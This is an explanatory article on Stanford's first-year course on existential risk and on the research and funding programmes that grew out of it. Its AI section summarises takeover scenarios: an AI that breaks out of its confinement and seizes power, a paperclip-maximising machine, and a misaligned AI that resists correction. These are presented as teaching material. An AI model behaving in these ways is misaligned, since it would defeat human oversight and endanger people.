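# Preventing Human Extinction: Stanford's first-year course on existential risk and AI

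## How the course began and who has taught it

Preventing Human Extinction is a course for first-year students at Stanford University. It covers four threats that could cause human extinction or near-extinction within the next hundred years: pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction and artificial intelligence (AI). It also covers why people find such dangers so hard to take seriously. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, created the course and first taught it in spring 2019. Luby still teaches it. Its catalogue number is COLLEGE 107, but it appears as THINK 65 in older accounts. The four-unit course runs in the spring quarter. Each week, students attend two 50-minute lectures by a professor and two 50-minute discussion sections led by a teaching fellow, the usual format for courses in *Global Perspectives*, the list from which first-year students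 choose.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover, even if some people survived. In teaching notes from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, the term covers any threat of "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential that intelligent life on Earth has for a good future. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that includes all existential risks, along with other risks of harm on a world scale.

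COVID-19 arrived in the course's second year and moved the lectures to Zoom. It was a global catastrophe in the broad sense, because it did harm all over the world, but the teachers did not treat it as an existential threat. Edwards called it "very dangerous and disruptive" but "not an extinction risk" in The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). Luby said a disaster short of extinction would qualify only if people lost all their science and art, most were unable to read, and there was "no hope of recovery", which no one expected of COVID-19. Both men thought an engineered disease was more likely to cause extinction.

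Writers on the subject do not always distinguish global catastrophic risks from existential risks. Luby's description comes from The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), which uses "global catastrophic risks" to mean those that threaten to destroy civilization or the species. That is close to the definition of existential risk, and it explains how the newspaper could report that the course had not treated COVID-19 as a global catastrophic risk. Stanford also uses a broader category. Preventing Human Extinction counts towards a specialised track within one of the university's majors, and the disasters studied in that track can be as local as a threat to one large city, according to *Catastrophic Risks and Solutions (CRS)* from Stanford's Program in Science, Technology, and Society. Edwards gave the example of a big earthquake in the San Francisco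 Bay Area.

### An email to a stranger

Luby grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, next to an air command base. According to The Stanford Daily, he considered the base especially vulnerable to Soviet nuclear missiles, and living there made him think about human extinction. He recalled in Stanford University's *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* that these thoughts led him towards infectious disease and global public health in medical school. He later spent time at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and became a professor of medicine at Stanford. He thinks the danger is about as old as he is, because he doubts that humans could have destroyed civilization before they built nuclear arsenals.

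In the summer of 2017 he wrote to Edwards, whom he had never met. Edwards had just accepted a post at Stanford and was still living in Ann Arbor, where he taught at the University of Michigan. Edwards later told The Stanford Daily that the email read, "Do you want to teach a course on preventing human extinction?" By his own account, he said yes within half an hour.

Edwards was a good person to email. He had worked on climate change for some thirty years, and before that mainly on the role of computers in nuclear war. Of the two main books listed in his *Curriculum Vitae*, *The Closed World* (1996) is about computers and political language in Cold War America, and *A Vast Machine* (2010) is about climate data and the computer models built on them. He had also taught at Stanford for much of the 1990s. He describes himself as "an apocalypse guy" in Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools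 like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

Between them, the founders had professional knowledge of disease, nuclear war and climate, but they knew less about AI. Edwards had been writing about its military uses since the mid-1980s, when he published an article in *The Nation* on whether "intelligent weapons" were feasible, though he wrote as a historian and critic. Neither man built AI systems or did technical research on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. When they divided the lectures in spring 2020, Edwards took nuclear war and the environment, and Luby, the epidemiologist, took pandemics and AI.

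That division mattered because the two professors disagreed about AI, and at least in 2020, Luby, the more worried of the two, taught first-year students about it. Edwards had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, problems he calls "ultraserious", but he found that some cared more about human-level AI that might wipe out humanity. In 2023 he told a reporter that AI seizing all the computers it would need to do that was "not happening", since too many humans were "in the loop" and would be for 20 or 30 years. He still ranked climate change above rogue AI, though the arrival of ChatGPT had persuaded him that there should be room to think about AI safety. Luby seemed to find the argument that AI could cause human extinction convincing, and by 2023 he had reordered his AI lessons to help students see imminent risks. He also said that nobody needed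 to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns, referring to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good and counts existential risk among its main causes.

### Why a university, and why first-year students

In a public lecture weeks before the first class, Luby explained why he was looking to universities. Meetup's *Can We Avert Imminent Human Extinction?* (2019) gives the date as 13 February 2019. He saw three possible outcomes for humanity by 2100: extinction, a collapse of civilization with few survivors, or a thriving society. He said AI could cause extinction without turning evil, simply by being competent and indifferent. For example, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn every living thing into paperclips.

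In Stanford University's *What's likely to cause human extinction* (2019), Luby considered who should work on the problem. He said that governments tend to look only a short way ahead, charities and other non-governmental organisations have little money, and companies have no incentive to protect humanity. Universities, he said, have experts in many fields, a commitment to research that crosses those fields, and plenty of young people with fresh ideas.

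Taken alone, this is an argument for research, but not necessarily for a class. Luby gave a reason for a class a year later, when he said that Stanford was "training leaders for the future" and that a class could tell those future leaders to take the issues seriously. Edwards said that people respond to immediate threats by instinct, and that a university's job is to help students go beyond that and reason from evidence, which is especially hard when the possibilities are terrifying enough to paralyse. Both reasons depend on what students do after the course, which neither founder could have known when planning it.

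The planning took place mostly in 2018. Some accounts date the course's origin to that year, which is roughly consistent with an email in 2017 and a first class in spring 2019. Stanford University's spring 2026 article *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* credits Luby alone with developing the course. The idea was certainly his, but Edwards helped develop the course and taught it from the beginning.

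Almost 100 students came in 2019, when 40 were expected. Luby said that he and Edwards "were surprised that it generated so much interest". About 100 came in the second year too.

### From THINK 65 to COLLEGE 107

The course has been part of two Stanford programmes. The first, Thinking Matters, was introduced in 2012 and required each first-year student to take one course from a varied list, mostly lecture courses with smaller sections attached. *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), the syllabus for spring 2020, lists five Thinking Matters fellows in charge of seven sections, or about fourteen students to a section. Besides meeting the first-year requirement, the course counted towards two of the university's breadth requirements, Social Inquiry and Scientific Method and Analysis.

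Civic, Liberal, and Global Education, or COLLEGE, took over as the first-year requirement in autumn 2021. Its faculty director, the French scholar Dan Edelstein, wanted to give first-year students a shared intellectual experience, as he explained in The Stanford Daily's *New first-year requirement to debut next fall* (2021). Everyone in the programme therefore takes the same course on the purpose of a college education in autumn and the same course on citizenship in winter. In spring, students choose from about ten courses with a global theme, including Preventing Human Extinction and courses on viruses, democracy and science fiction. A few older programmes, such as Structured Liberal Education, also satisfy the requirement.

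No known source gives the year in which THINK 65 became COLLEGE 107. Thinking Matters was last the requirement in the 2020–21 academic year, according to Stanford University's *Faculty alter new first-year requirement because of continuing pandemic*. Stanford kept offering some of the old courses while it phased them out, as Edelstein wrote in History News Network's *Stanford's New First-Year Curriculum Wants to Leave the Culture War Behind*. Because the course runs only in spring, the change probably came in 2022 or 2023.

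Because the course satisfies a requirement, its students can come from any part of the university, which gives Luby the broad audience he wanted. The requirement also makes the enrolment figures hard to interpret. The hundred or so students of 2019 had to take some Thinking Matters course, so their choice shows only that they preferred this one to the others.

Even so, many students who signed up for THINK 65 probably already had a leaning towards one of its four subjects. When Stanford reviewed Thinking Matters, it found that students typically did not choose a course outside their primary interest, according to the university's *COLLEGE prepares students for a lifetime of inquiry*. But a future doctor could have come for the pandemics and an environmentalist for the climate, and a head count cannot distinguish them from students who came for the AI.

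Enrollment numbers from the COLLEGE years are even weaker evidence of student interest. Stanford assigns students to the spring quarter the previous August and asks for their course preferences in the winter, so some may arrive with no special wish to study extinction. The requirement has also changed. COLLEGE required one course in its first year and two from 2022–23, which let students skip a quarter. In May 2026 the Faculty Senate voted to require all three from 2026–27 (The Stanford Daily, *University extends COLLEGE to three quarters, defending liberal arts requirements*, 2026). If enrollment in Preventing Human Extinction grows in spring 2027, the new rule alone could explain the increase.

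### The teachers since 2019

Edwards and Luby taught the course together in its first two years. There is less evidence about who taught it after that. Daniel Zimmer, a political theorist, lists himself in his CV as "instructor of record" for spring 2025. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Cornell on humanity and the end of the world, then came to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) in 2022 as a postdoctoral fellow under Edwards. He has been a COLLEGE lecturer since autumn 2024. It is unclear from the CV whether he gave the lectures or led sections. Sections seem more likely, because he uses the same title for the autumn and winter courses that all COLLEGE students take, and those have many teachers.

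Luby was lecturing in spring 2026, and COLLEGE's own page lists only him for the course. He is also the only instructor listed for spring 2027, with lectures on Monday and Wednesday afternoons. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a research and student programme that Luby and Edwards set up in 2020, still lists both of the course's founders as its teachers on its *Courses* web page, but that entry is almost certainly out of date.

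Edwards has left Stanford. On 5 November 2025, *The Wire* (2025), a newsletter of Stanford's Program in Science, Technology, and Society, reported that he was retiring from the university to become Distinguished Professor at the Wits Institute for Social and Economic Research in Johannesburg. He had directed the programme, and the historian Thomas Mullaney took over as director in January 2026. No known source records when Edwards gave his last lecture in the course or whether he is still involved in it from South Africa.

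## What the class teaches, week by week

The fullest public record of the class is the syllabus that Edwards and Luby wrote for spring 2020. That year was unusual because students took the class online and the teachers added more discussion of pandemics in response to COVID-19. That spring's class had nineteen lectures over ten weeks.

| Theme | Lectures | Dates in 2020 | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
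| Framing | 2 | 6 and 8 April | Scenarios for 2100; wicked problems |
| Pandemics | 2 | 13 and 15 April | Natural disease; synthetic biology |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 20 and 22 April | Deterrence and nuclear winter; arms control |
| Planetary boundaries | 2 | 27 and 29 April | Earth's limits; coping with climate change |
| Artificial intelligence | 2 | 4 and 11 May | Narrow, general and superintelligent AI; how to shape a superintelligence |
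| Cognitive bias and forecasting | 2 | 6 and 13 May | Why people neglect extinction; why prediction is hard |
| Complex systems | 2 | 18 and 20 May | Path dependence; "silver buckshot" |
| Whether and how to act | 5 | 27 May to 10 June | The value of survival; hard problems; resilience; storytelling; personal choices |

AI took up about a tenth of the lectures, the same share as each of the other three threats. More than half of the lectures were about how people think about such dangers and what they can do about them. AI was the only threat with a required book, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. The only other required book was Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, on errors of judgement.

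### Disease, war and the environment

Luby began with natural disease, and students read about the influenza of 1918. His second lecture was on synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms or parts of them. One reading was a news article about Canadian researchers who had rebuilt an extinct poxvirus for $100,000 with DNA they ordered by mail. At that price, governments are no longer the only possible attackers, so Luby asked how anyone could counteract threats that are cheap and widely available. He had raised the same worry in a public talk in February 2019. According to Stanford University's account, he said "there's no shortage of sociopaths" and gave the example of someone using the gene-editing technique CRISPR to make bird flu airborne.

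For nuclear war, Edwards assigned a timeline of close calls and an exercise on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two rival states each choose whether to arm or disarm. Arming looks safer whatever the other side does, so both arm and end up worse off than if both had disarmed. Students also read Alan Robock and Owen Toon on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests around the world, including the attacker's. Nuclear winter is the main reason to include nuclear war in a course on extinction, since the explosions alone would leave most of the world's people alive.

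The environmental lectures used the idea of planetary boundaries, which are limits to how far people can safely disturb the systems that support life. One boundary is for climate change, and Edwards also listed ocean acidification, phosphorus and fresh water.

### Why people neglect extinction

Luby devoted the lecture of 6 May to the question of why people don't take extinction scenarios more seriously. He gave three psychological reasons.

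One is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes readily to mind. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so no example comes to mind. In the assigned article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that availability makes some risks stand out whatever their real size, and that the United States will probably act strongly on climate change only after incidents that make the harm tangible. Luby saw the bias in his own teaching. He told Stanford University in 2020 that he had always used the 1918 flu as the most salient example of a pandemic, and would use COVID-19 from then on.

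Another is short-term bias. People tend to prefer a smaller benefit now to a larger one later, and the benefits of preventing extinction may be decades or more away. Students read part of a review by the psychologist Adam Bulley and colleagues on whether imagining future events in detail can change such choices. The last is optimism, for which Luby assigned Kahneman's chapter on entrepreneurs who overrate their chances of success.

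These biases are also why the course assigns fiction. "It's difficult to get our minds around what a nuclear winter would be like," Luby said, and he thought academic reading was a poor way to do it. A story gives students an example they otherwise lack. For the first nuclear lecture, they read Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains", in which an automated house keeps cooking and cleaning after a nuclear war has killed the family that lived there.

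But a vivid story makes an event seem more likely whether or not it is. Another Kahneman chapter on the reading list, "The Illusion of Understanding", warns in part that people turn the past into a tidy story, believe they could have foreseen it, and become too confident about the future. Luby's use of fiction makes sense if students start out underrating all four dangers, as he believed. It can't help them decide which one deserves the most attention, because the danger with the best story would seem more likely for that reason alone.

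The 13 May lecture was on forecasting, and its first topic was "profound epistemological uncertainty." Forecasters of ordinary events can improve by checking old predictions against results, but nobody can do that with human extinction, so even an unbiased forecaster would have little evidence to work from.

### Wicked problems and silver buckshot

In the second lecture, Edwards introduced the "wicked problem", a term planners coined for a problem with no easy or permanent solution. People disagree about how to define such a problem, and each attempt to solve it changes the situation. He later added "super wicked" problems, from an article on climate change by Kelly Levin and colleagues. These have four further features: time is running out, the people causing the problem are also trying to solve it, no central authority is strong enough to deal with it, and policymakers irrationally put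 off action.

Levin and colleagues look for a solution in path dependence, the tendency of early decisions to constrain later ones even when better options appear. Luby's example in 2026 was the QWERTY keyboard, which people keep using because everyone has already learned it. Path dependence usually makes reform harder, but it can also protect a reform once enough people rely on it. Edwards therefore asked students to look for levers that are "easy to pull, hard to reverse".

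The course's term for a sensible response is "silver buckshot", meaning many partial measures that together reduce a danger. A silver bullet is a single cure, and Luby connected its appeal with films in which a lone hero saves the day. In his 2019 talk he had already listed searching for a cure-all among the mental habits people must overcome, alongside short-term thinking and unrealistic optimism.

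Students saw the idea applied in Project Drawdown, a ranked list of climate solutions. They also read Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who argued that cities, regions and nations can all act on climate change without waiting for one global agreement. But some measures achieve too little to be worth pursuing. Edwards told The Stanford Daily in June 2020 that changes in individual behaviour during the pandemic were reducing global carbon dioxide emissions by only 5 to 8%, and concluded that large cuts would have to come from changes to infrastructure.

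Silver buckshot suits climate change particularly well because every tonne of carbon dioxide that people avoid emitting reduces the damage a little. It is less clear how well the approach suits an AI that could cause extinction in a single failure. Partial measures could still make that failure less likely, but people might not observe any partial success beforehand.

### The two lectures on AI

Luby's first AI lecture, on 4 May, covered the risks of narrow AI, the prospects for artificial general intelligence and the path from there to superintelligence. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence would match people across most intellectual work, and a superintelligence would far exceed them.

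Both readings for that day were about what people might do with AI, and neither subject requires a machine that escapes human control. Kelsey Piper's 2019 article for Vox is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who said that the term "killer robots" makes people think of the Terminator, when the real danger is "simpler technologies that are much nearer". According to Futurism's summary of the article, these might be drones that use facial recognition to attack only the people they identify. Elsa Kania's 2018 article is about China's ambitions in AI and whether they threaten the future of democracy.

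The lecture also covered the question "Can an artificial intelligence have goals?" This matters because misaligned AI is by definition AI that pursues the wrong goals. The syllabus doesn't record Luby's answer, but Tegmark gives one elsewhere in *Life 3.0*. He argues that a heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that matters, even without feelings or consciousness, because the simplest explanation of its behaviour is that it is trying to hit a target.

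The paperclip machine in Luby's 2019 talk has a goal in the same sense. More paperclips require more material, living things are made of usable material, and the machine has no instruction to spare them. The argument assumes that the machine becomes capable enough to overcome human resistance and that its makers fail to give it a goal that includes human survival. Edwards has disputed the first assumption.

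The second AI lecture, on 11 May, was entirely about superintelligence. It covered possible outcomes, common myths, the limited chance to learn from experience, and what to do. The reading was the prelude to *Life 3.0* and two parts of its fourth chapter. In the prelude, the Omega team, a secret group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at designing better AI. Prometheus improves itself and earns money online for the team, first from small paid tasks and then from films. The team keeps control of Prometheus throughout, and uses the wealth, and later its own news media, to gain political influence until it effectively controls the world.

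In the "Totalitarianism" part of the fourth chapter, Tegmark considers what happens if the people who control Prometheus want a lasting dictatorship. In another part, "Prometheus Takes Over the World", the AI breaks out of the computers that confine it and takes power. The readings over the two lectures therefore moved from people misusing simple AI, to people misusing a superintelligence, to a superintelligence that nobody controls, the only one of the three that is misaligned AI.

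People might have little chance to learn from mistakes with a superintelligence. They have usually made technology safe after accidents. Tegmark's examples are the fire extinguisher and the seat belt, which came after fire and cars. This works only if people can still make corrections after the accident. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent corrections, since they would stop it from achieving that goal, and it might be clever enough to succeed. The weak point in this argument is its assumption about speed. People may get no warning if AI improves as suddenly as Prometheus does, but if it improves gradually, weaker systems will go wrong first in ways that people can survive and study.

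None of the assigned AI readings covered technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Such research existed by 2020, including work on how a system can follow its instructions literally while defeating their purpose. AI was also the only one of the four threats without an academic journal article among its readings, which were two online articles and parts of a popular book. That was a reasonable choice for first-year students from any subject, but it taught them more about the danger than about the work on it. Edwards said the course was designed "to never talk only about the problem". Arms control and climate policy each took up most of a lecture, but the only AI topic clearly about solutions was "What to do?", the last topic of the second lecture.

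### Whether and how to act

By late May the students had heard about all four threats, and Luby asked whether people should try to prevent human extinction at all. The readings offered two different reasons. Jason Matheny's 2007 article in *Risk Analysis* argues from expected value that even if extinction is very unlikely, a small reduction in the risk could be worth a great deal, because preventing extinction would preserve all future human lives. That conclusion depends on counting people who do not yet exist. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from people alive today. He argues that if they knew humanity would die out soon after their own deaths, much of what they care about would lose its point. A reader who gives no weight to possible future people could still accept Scheffler's reason.

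The next lectures were more practical. One was on how people have dealt with complex problems before, and another was on resilience, including measures that would help against several threats at once. Timothy Maher and Seth Baum's reading on recovery from a global catastrophe fits the same approach, since survivors would need food and working institutions whatever the cause. The final lecture, "Personal pathways", was about what students might do themselves. Its two listed topics, "Many potential pathways" and "Matters for creative choice", didn't single out AI or any other career.

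### Grades and the term paper

Lecture attendance counted for 10% of the grade, with a short online quiz after each lecture. Attendance and participation in the discussion sections counted for 30%, and a student with more than two unexcused absences from section lost a full letter grade. The remaining 60% was for writing, all of it for a term-long project in which each student researched one threat. Henry Bradley, for example, chose nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and Zixian Ma chose extinction through misaligned AI.

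The project had four stages. The example below shows how a paper on misaligned AI could have gone, and does not describe Ma's paper.

1. For the annotated bibliography, due on 26 April, the student collects sources and explains the use of each. These might include *Life 3.0* and a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is far off.
2. For the "Pathway + Obstacles" essay, due on 10 May, the student sets out the steps to extinction. A company trains a very capable system, the system learns a goal that differs from the intended one, and it resists correction. The obstacles might include competition between companies and the optimism of their founders.
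3. In the week of 18 May, the student discusses the draft with classmates and the section leader. A revision memo and an outline of the final paper follow on 24 May.
4. The final paper, due on 12 June, brings together the threat and the possible responses.

Students who wrote about misaligned AI had to submit their bibliography eight days before Luby's first AI lecture, and their essay the day before the lecture on superintelligence. Students writing about pandemics or nuclear war had heard both lectures on their topic before the first deadline. Choosing misaligned AI is therefore better evidence of a student's existing interest than of the lectures' influence.

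### Guest speakers

Only two guests in the class are on record. Michaela Bronstein, a literary scholar at Stanford, gave the lecture "How Narrative Makes Us Think the Unthinkable" on 8 June 2020, for which students read stories by Lydia Millet, David Mitchell and Margaret Atwood. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher, spoke in Luby's lecture in April 2026. Luby also added Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse, to the course. There may have been other guests, since no public list of speakers covers the years between the two lectures.

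Kemp visited in a week when the class was studying path dependence. According to Stanford University, he described the nuclear arms race as a "feedback loop" in which one country builds weapons to deter its rivals and the rivals build more in response, which gives the first country a new reason to build. This is a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma from the 2020 syllabus. Kemp thought people could break such loops, and gave the example of ancient Athens, where citizens used lotteries to share public duties and keep a few people from gaining too much power. He then asked the students for their own ideas.

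Kemp made his case about AI outside the class, at an event on 21 April for first-year students across the COLLEGE programme. He argued that private companies should not make decisions about humanity's survival alone, and that juries of ordinary citizens, briefed by experts, could have a say. He also advised students to choose careers that don't deepen the risks they worry about. His proposal concerns who decides what AI companies may build. It would not by itself make a system safe, but a jury could refuse permission until someone explained how to do that.

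Holz and Evans (2024) scheduled a different guest each week for *Are We Doomed?*, a similar course at the University of Chicago, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for a class on superintelligence and the alignment problem. Stanford's students mostly heard from the same two professors all term, which gave them more time on the ideas that connect the threats.

### Changes since 2020

No syllabus later than 2020 appears to be public, so only some of the changes since then are known. The order of topics has changed, with path dependence taught on 18 May in 2020 but in April in 2026. The 2020 course description included role-playing, which a later description on the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's website leaves out. The later description also lists political and economic barriers to prevention alongside the earlier psychological and social ones.

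The only recorded change to the AI lessons is the reordering that Anchorage Daily News reported in 2023. Any new readings are unknown. Descriptions of the AI threat also vary. In 2020 The Stanford Daily called it "misaligned artificial intelligence", while the university's own article referred to "malevolent uses" of AI, which would make people responsible. Stanford University's current catalogue entry lists "hostile artificial intelligence", although Luby's paperclip machine is not hostile. The university's 2026 article on Kemp's visit gives the course's subjects as climate change, nuclear war and pathogens. It omits AI, which is still in the catalogue entry.

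## The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and its link to the class

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) grew out of the class. By May 2020, a year after first teaching the class, Luby and Edwards were leading SERI, which paid students to do research and held conferences. In late 2021 SERI also started a training programme for AI safety researchers, which has since become independent and took 120 people in summer 2026.

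### From a class to an organisation

The demand for the class in 2019 surprised its teachers. Luby told The Stanford Daily in May 2020 that "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan" had afterwards contacted him and Edwards, and that Open Philanthropy had also contacted him. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, made large grants to reduce global catastrophic risks. Luby said the conversation turned to how they could "build skills and capacities" for students who took such risks seriously.

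The article apparently first credited Jeyapragasan with connecting the two professors to Open Philanthropy's money. On 22 May, two days after publication, the newspaper issued a correction saying he had not. It is unclear how Open Philanthropy heard about the class, but it may have been through CISAC, which it already supported and where both professors were fellows.

In December 2019, before the initiative was founded, Open Philanthropy awarded Stanford $250,000 for student education about global catastrophic risks, according to the foundation's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. The grant was to help Luby and Edwards, who taught "Preventing Human Extinction", expand their activities, including student research and a speaker series. They had taught the course only once by then.

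Stanford launched SERI on 15 May 2020 within the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Its partners were CISAC, the Program in Science, Technology and Society, Stanford Global Health and the campus effective altruism community. The Stanford Daily reported that about 20 undergraduates were involved by June, including former students of the class and members of Stanford Effective Altruism.

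Accounts differ on who deserves credit for SERI. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* names Jeyapragasan and the group's members as its founders. The Stanford Daily called Luby and Edwards SERI's co-leaders and, in another correction, said that Jeyapragasan had helped design it with others. Both accounts are probably partly right, since the professors had the university posts and grants, while students did much of the organising.

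The class also led to a new track in the STS major, Catastrophic Risks and Solutions. Edwards directed the STS programme, so he was well placed to bring the subject into the major. The track let students continue studying the subject after their first year, and SERI hoped to connect its activities to the track.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy's second grant was $1.5 million over two years, six times as large as the first. Open Philanthropy again described Luby and Edwards as the course's teachers. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* dates the award to January 2021. The table also includes grants for SERI's summer fellowship that went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that gives university research groups administrative help.

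| Awarded | Amount | Recipient | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $250,000 | Stanford | Student research and a speaker series |
| January 2021 | $1,500,000 | SERI | Student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support |
| Probably 2021 | Up to $24,000 | SERI | Copies of *The Precipice* for people at a conference |
| Spring 2021 | $210,000 | BERI | Stipends for the summer fellowship |
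| June 2022 | $400,000 | BERI | The summer fellowship |
| After January 2021 | $630,000 | SERI | General support |

These grants add up to about $3 million. The exact date of the $630,000 gift is uncertain, but it probably came after June 2022. EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* put Open Philanthropy's total support at "over $1.5 million" as of that month, and with the gift the total would have been well above $2 million.

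Open Philanthropy had described the first two grants as support for student education. It placed the $630,000 gift under "growing and empowering the community" of people who work on global catastrophic risks, and it did not mention the course.

### Fellowships, conferences and new courses

SERI's first project was a remote summer research fellowship, which ran for ten weeks from 22 June to 28 August 2020 and offered each undergraduate $7,500. SERI planned to support 10 to 20 projects with Open Philanthropy's money. The stipends would have cost $75,000 to $150,000, or up to 60% of the first grant.

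Applicants had to propose a project and work with a mentor who knew the subject. Jeyapragasan said he was blown away by scores of detailed applications. The Stanford Daily reported that some covered issues such as nuclear policy and bioengineering, but most were about climate change. So although effective altruists had helped to design the programme, its first applicants were not mainly interested in AI.

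The projects SERI accepted included work on AI. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a 2021 recommendation to donors, gives two examples of early projects, a study of the "nuclear hotline" and a forecast of AI "takeoff" speeds, meaning how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. By then SERI was running the fellowship with researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, and about 70 people took part in summer 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* gives the aim of the 2022 grant as matching promising students with mentors in existential risk reduction.

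SERI also ran reading groups. Founders Pledge listed four, which covered introductory AI safety, biosecurity, the social sciences, and *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for copies of the book for people who attended the Stanford Existential Risks Conference, which SERI held on 17 and 18 April 2021. The student organisers counted more than 1,000 attendees from over 50 countries. The speakers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear arms treaty.

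For students interested in AI, the most useful addition was probably the courses taught by postdoctoral fellows at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). In 2021 SERI was looking for about $100,000 a year to hire a fellow who would do research and teach one or two undergraduate courses. It now lists three AI courses by its professors and postdoctoral fellows. Max Lamparth's Introduction to AI Safety covers technical alignment research, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and robustness (whether a system still works in unusual or hostile conditions). A basic knowledge of machine learning helps but is not required.

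That kind of research was missing from the 2020 reading list for Preventing Human Extinction, and it gave students who wanted to go beyond *Life 3.0* somewhere to continue. Lamparth's other course, Introduction to AI Governance, examines rules for AI within organisations, in national law and between countries. Anna Ferl's course covers technology and power, including the question of who or what has agency when people rely on AI. The grant descriptions don't mention postdoctoral fellows, so it is hard to tell who funded them.

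### Why Founders Pledge recommended SERI

Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on where to give money. It recommended SERI partly because few organisations worked on existential risk and a new one could change a lot with a modest donation. It also thought Stanford's reputation would help SERI attract prominent people, and that other leading universities might copy it.

Another argument was that a prestigious fellowship at Stanford could let doctoral students who care about existential risk start working on it sooner. Founders Pledge quoted the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, who said academics may regard very applied work as "not intellectually very demanding". Students may therefore put off such work until they have secure jobs.

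The argument closest to the class's purpose was that SERI could create a "talent pipeline". Founders Pledge found it "plausible" that SERI would persuade some students to spend all or part of their careers on existential risk, and that a few would become leading scholars or policymakers. But it gave no count of students who had changed their plans, and said the effect was likely to be "diffuse and slow" and difficult to measure. An undergraduate who became interested through SERI might not be able to do much for many years, and by then SERI would be only one of many influences on their career.

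The recommendation is also weaker evidence that SERI worked than it first appears, because it was not independent of SERI's main funder, Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's background research, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had also given it several unrelated grants.

The recommendation included a message from SERI about three years of teaching Preventing Human Extinction. SERI wrote that students knew about so many threats that they risked being "paralyzed by hopelessness", but that they responded with energy when someone analysed the threats clearly and with solutions in mind. This matches what Edwards said about the course's purpose, but it is the teachers' own impression, and it appeared in an appeal for money.

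Some of that money would have helped to pay Edwards, one of the class's teachers, who had no tenured post at Stanford and depended on grants and gifts. Founders Pledge suggested that $100,000 a year could cover part of his salary, and Open Philanthropy's second grant had already included "faculty support". SERI grew out of the class, and donations to SERI may have helped to keep Edwards at Stanford to teach it.

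### SERI MATS

The ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, known as SERI MATS and now just MATS, began with a small trial in late 2021. It aimed to get more people working on alignment theory, which at the time meant reasoning from first principles about how to align AI instead of running experiments. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor.

Participants were paid to spend ten hours a week on the trial for six weeks. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and then each took an existing piece of alignment research, explained it more clearly and extended it. Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to two months of original research. To find applicants, the organisers had asked discussion leaders on an AI safety course run from Cambridge to recommend promising participants. Applicants did not need to have taken Preventing Human Extinction or studied at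 Stanford.

MATS names Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith as its co-founders. Kidd had earned a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland and then done independent alignment research for SERI. Smith had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford. Stanford EA says that Jeyapragasan and its members "incubated" the programme, but neither its account nor MATS's mentions the class.

SERI gave the programme its name and its first organisers. The first round included office space and housing, according to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, which invited applications for a second round in Berkeley. By then the mentors included Evan Hubinger, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong. Open Philanthropy funded the programme through BERI, which helped with the finances. It gave $195,000 for the first round and $1,008,127 for the second, according to *Berkeley Existential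 Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. The second grant was entirely for AI and was four times the size of the grant that had started SERI's own student work.

MATS grew quickly. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes that summer's programme as its first at full scale, with 31 fellows and 7 mentors. A year later, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reported 60 scholars and 15 mentors and described the programme as "formerly SERI MATS".

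Grant records suggest that MATS separated from SERI in the second half of 2023. In June, Open Philanthropy still described MATS as SERI's programme when it gave $428,942 for the fourth cohort, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0*. In November it gave another $2,641,368, but Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* lists a different partner, AI Safety Support, and does not mention SERI.

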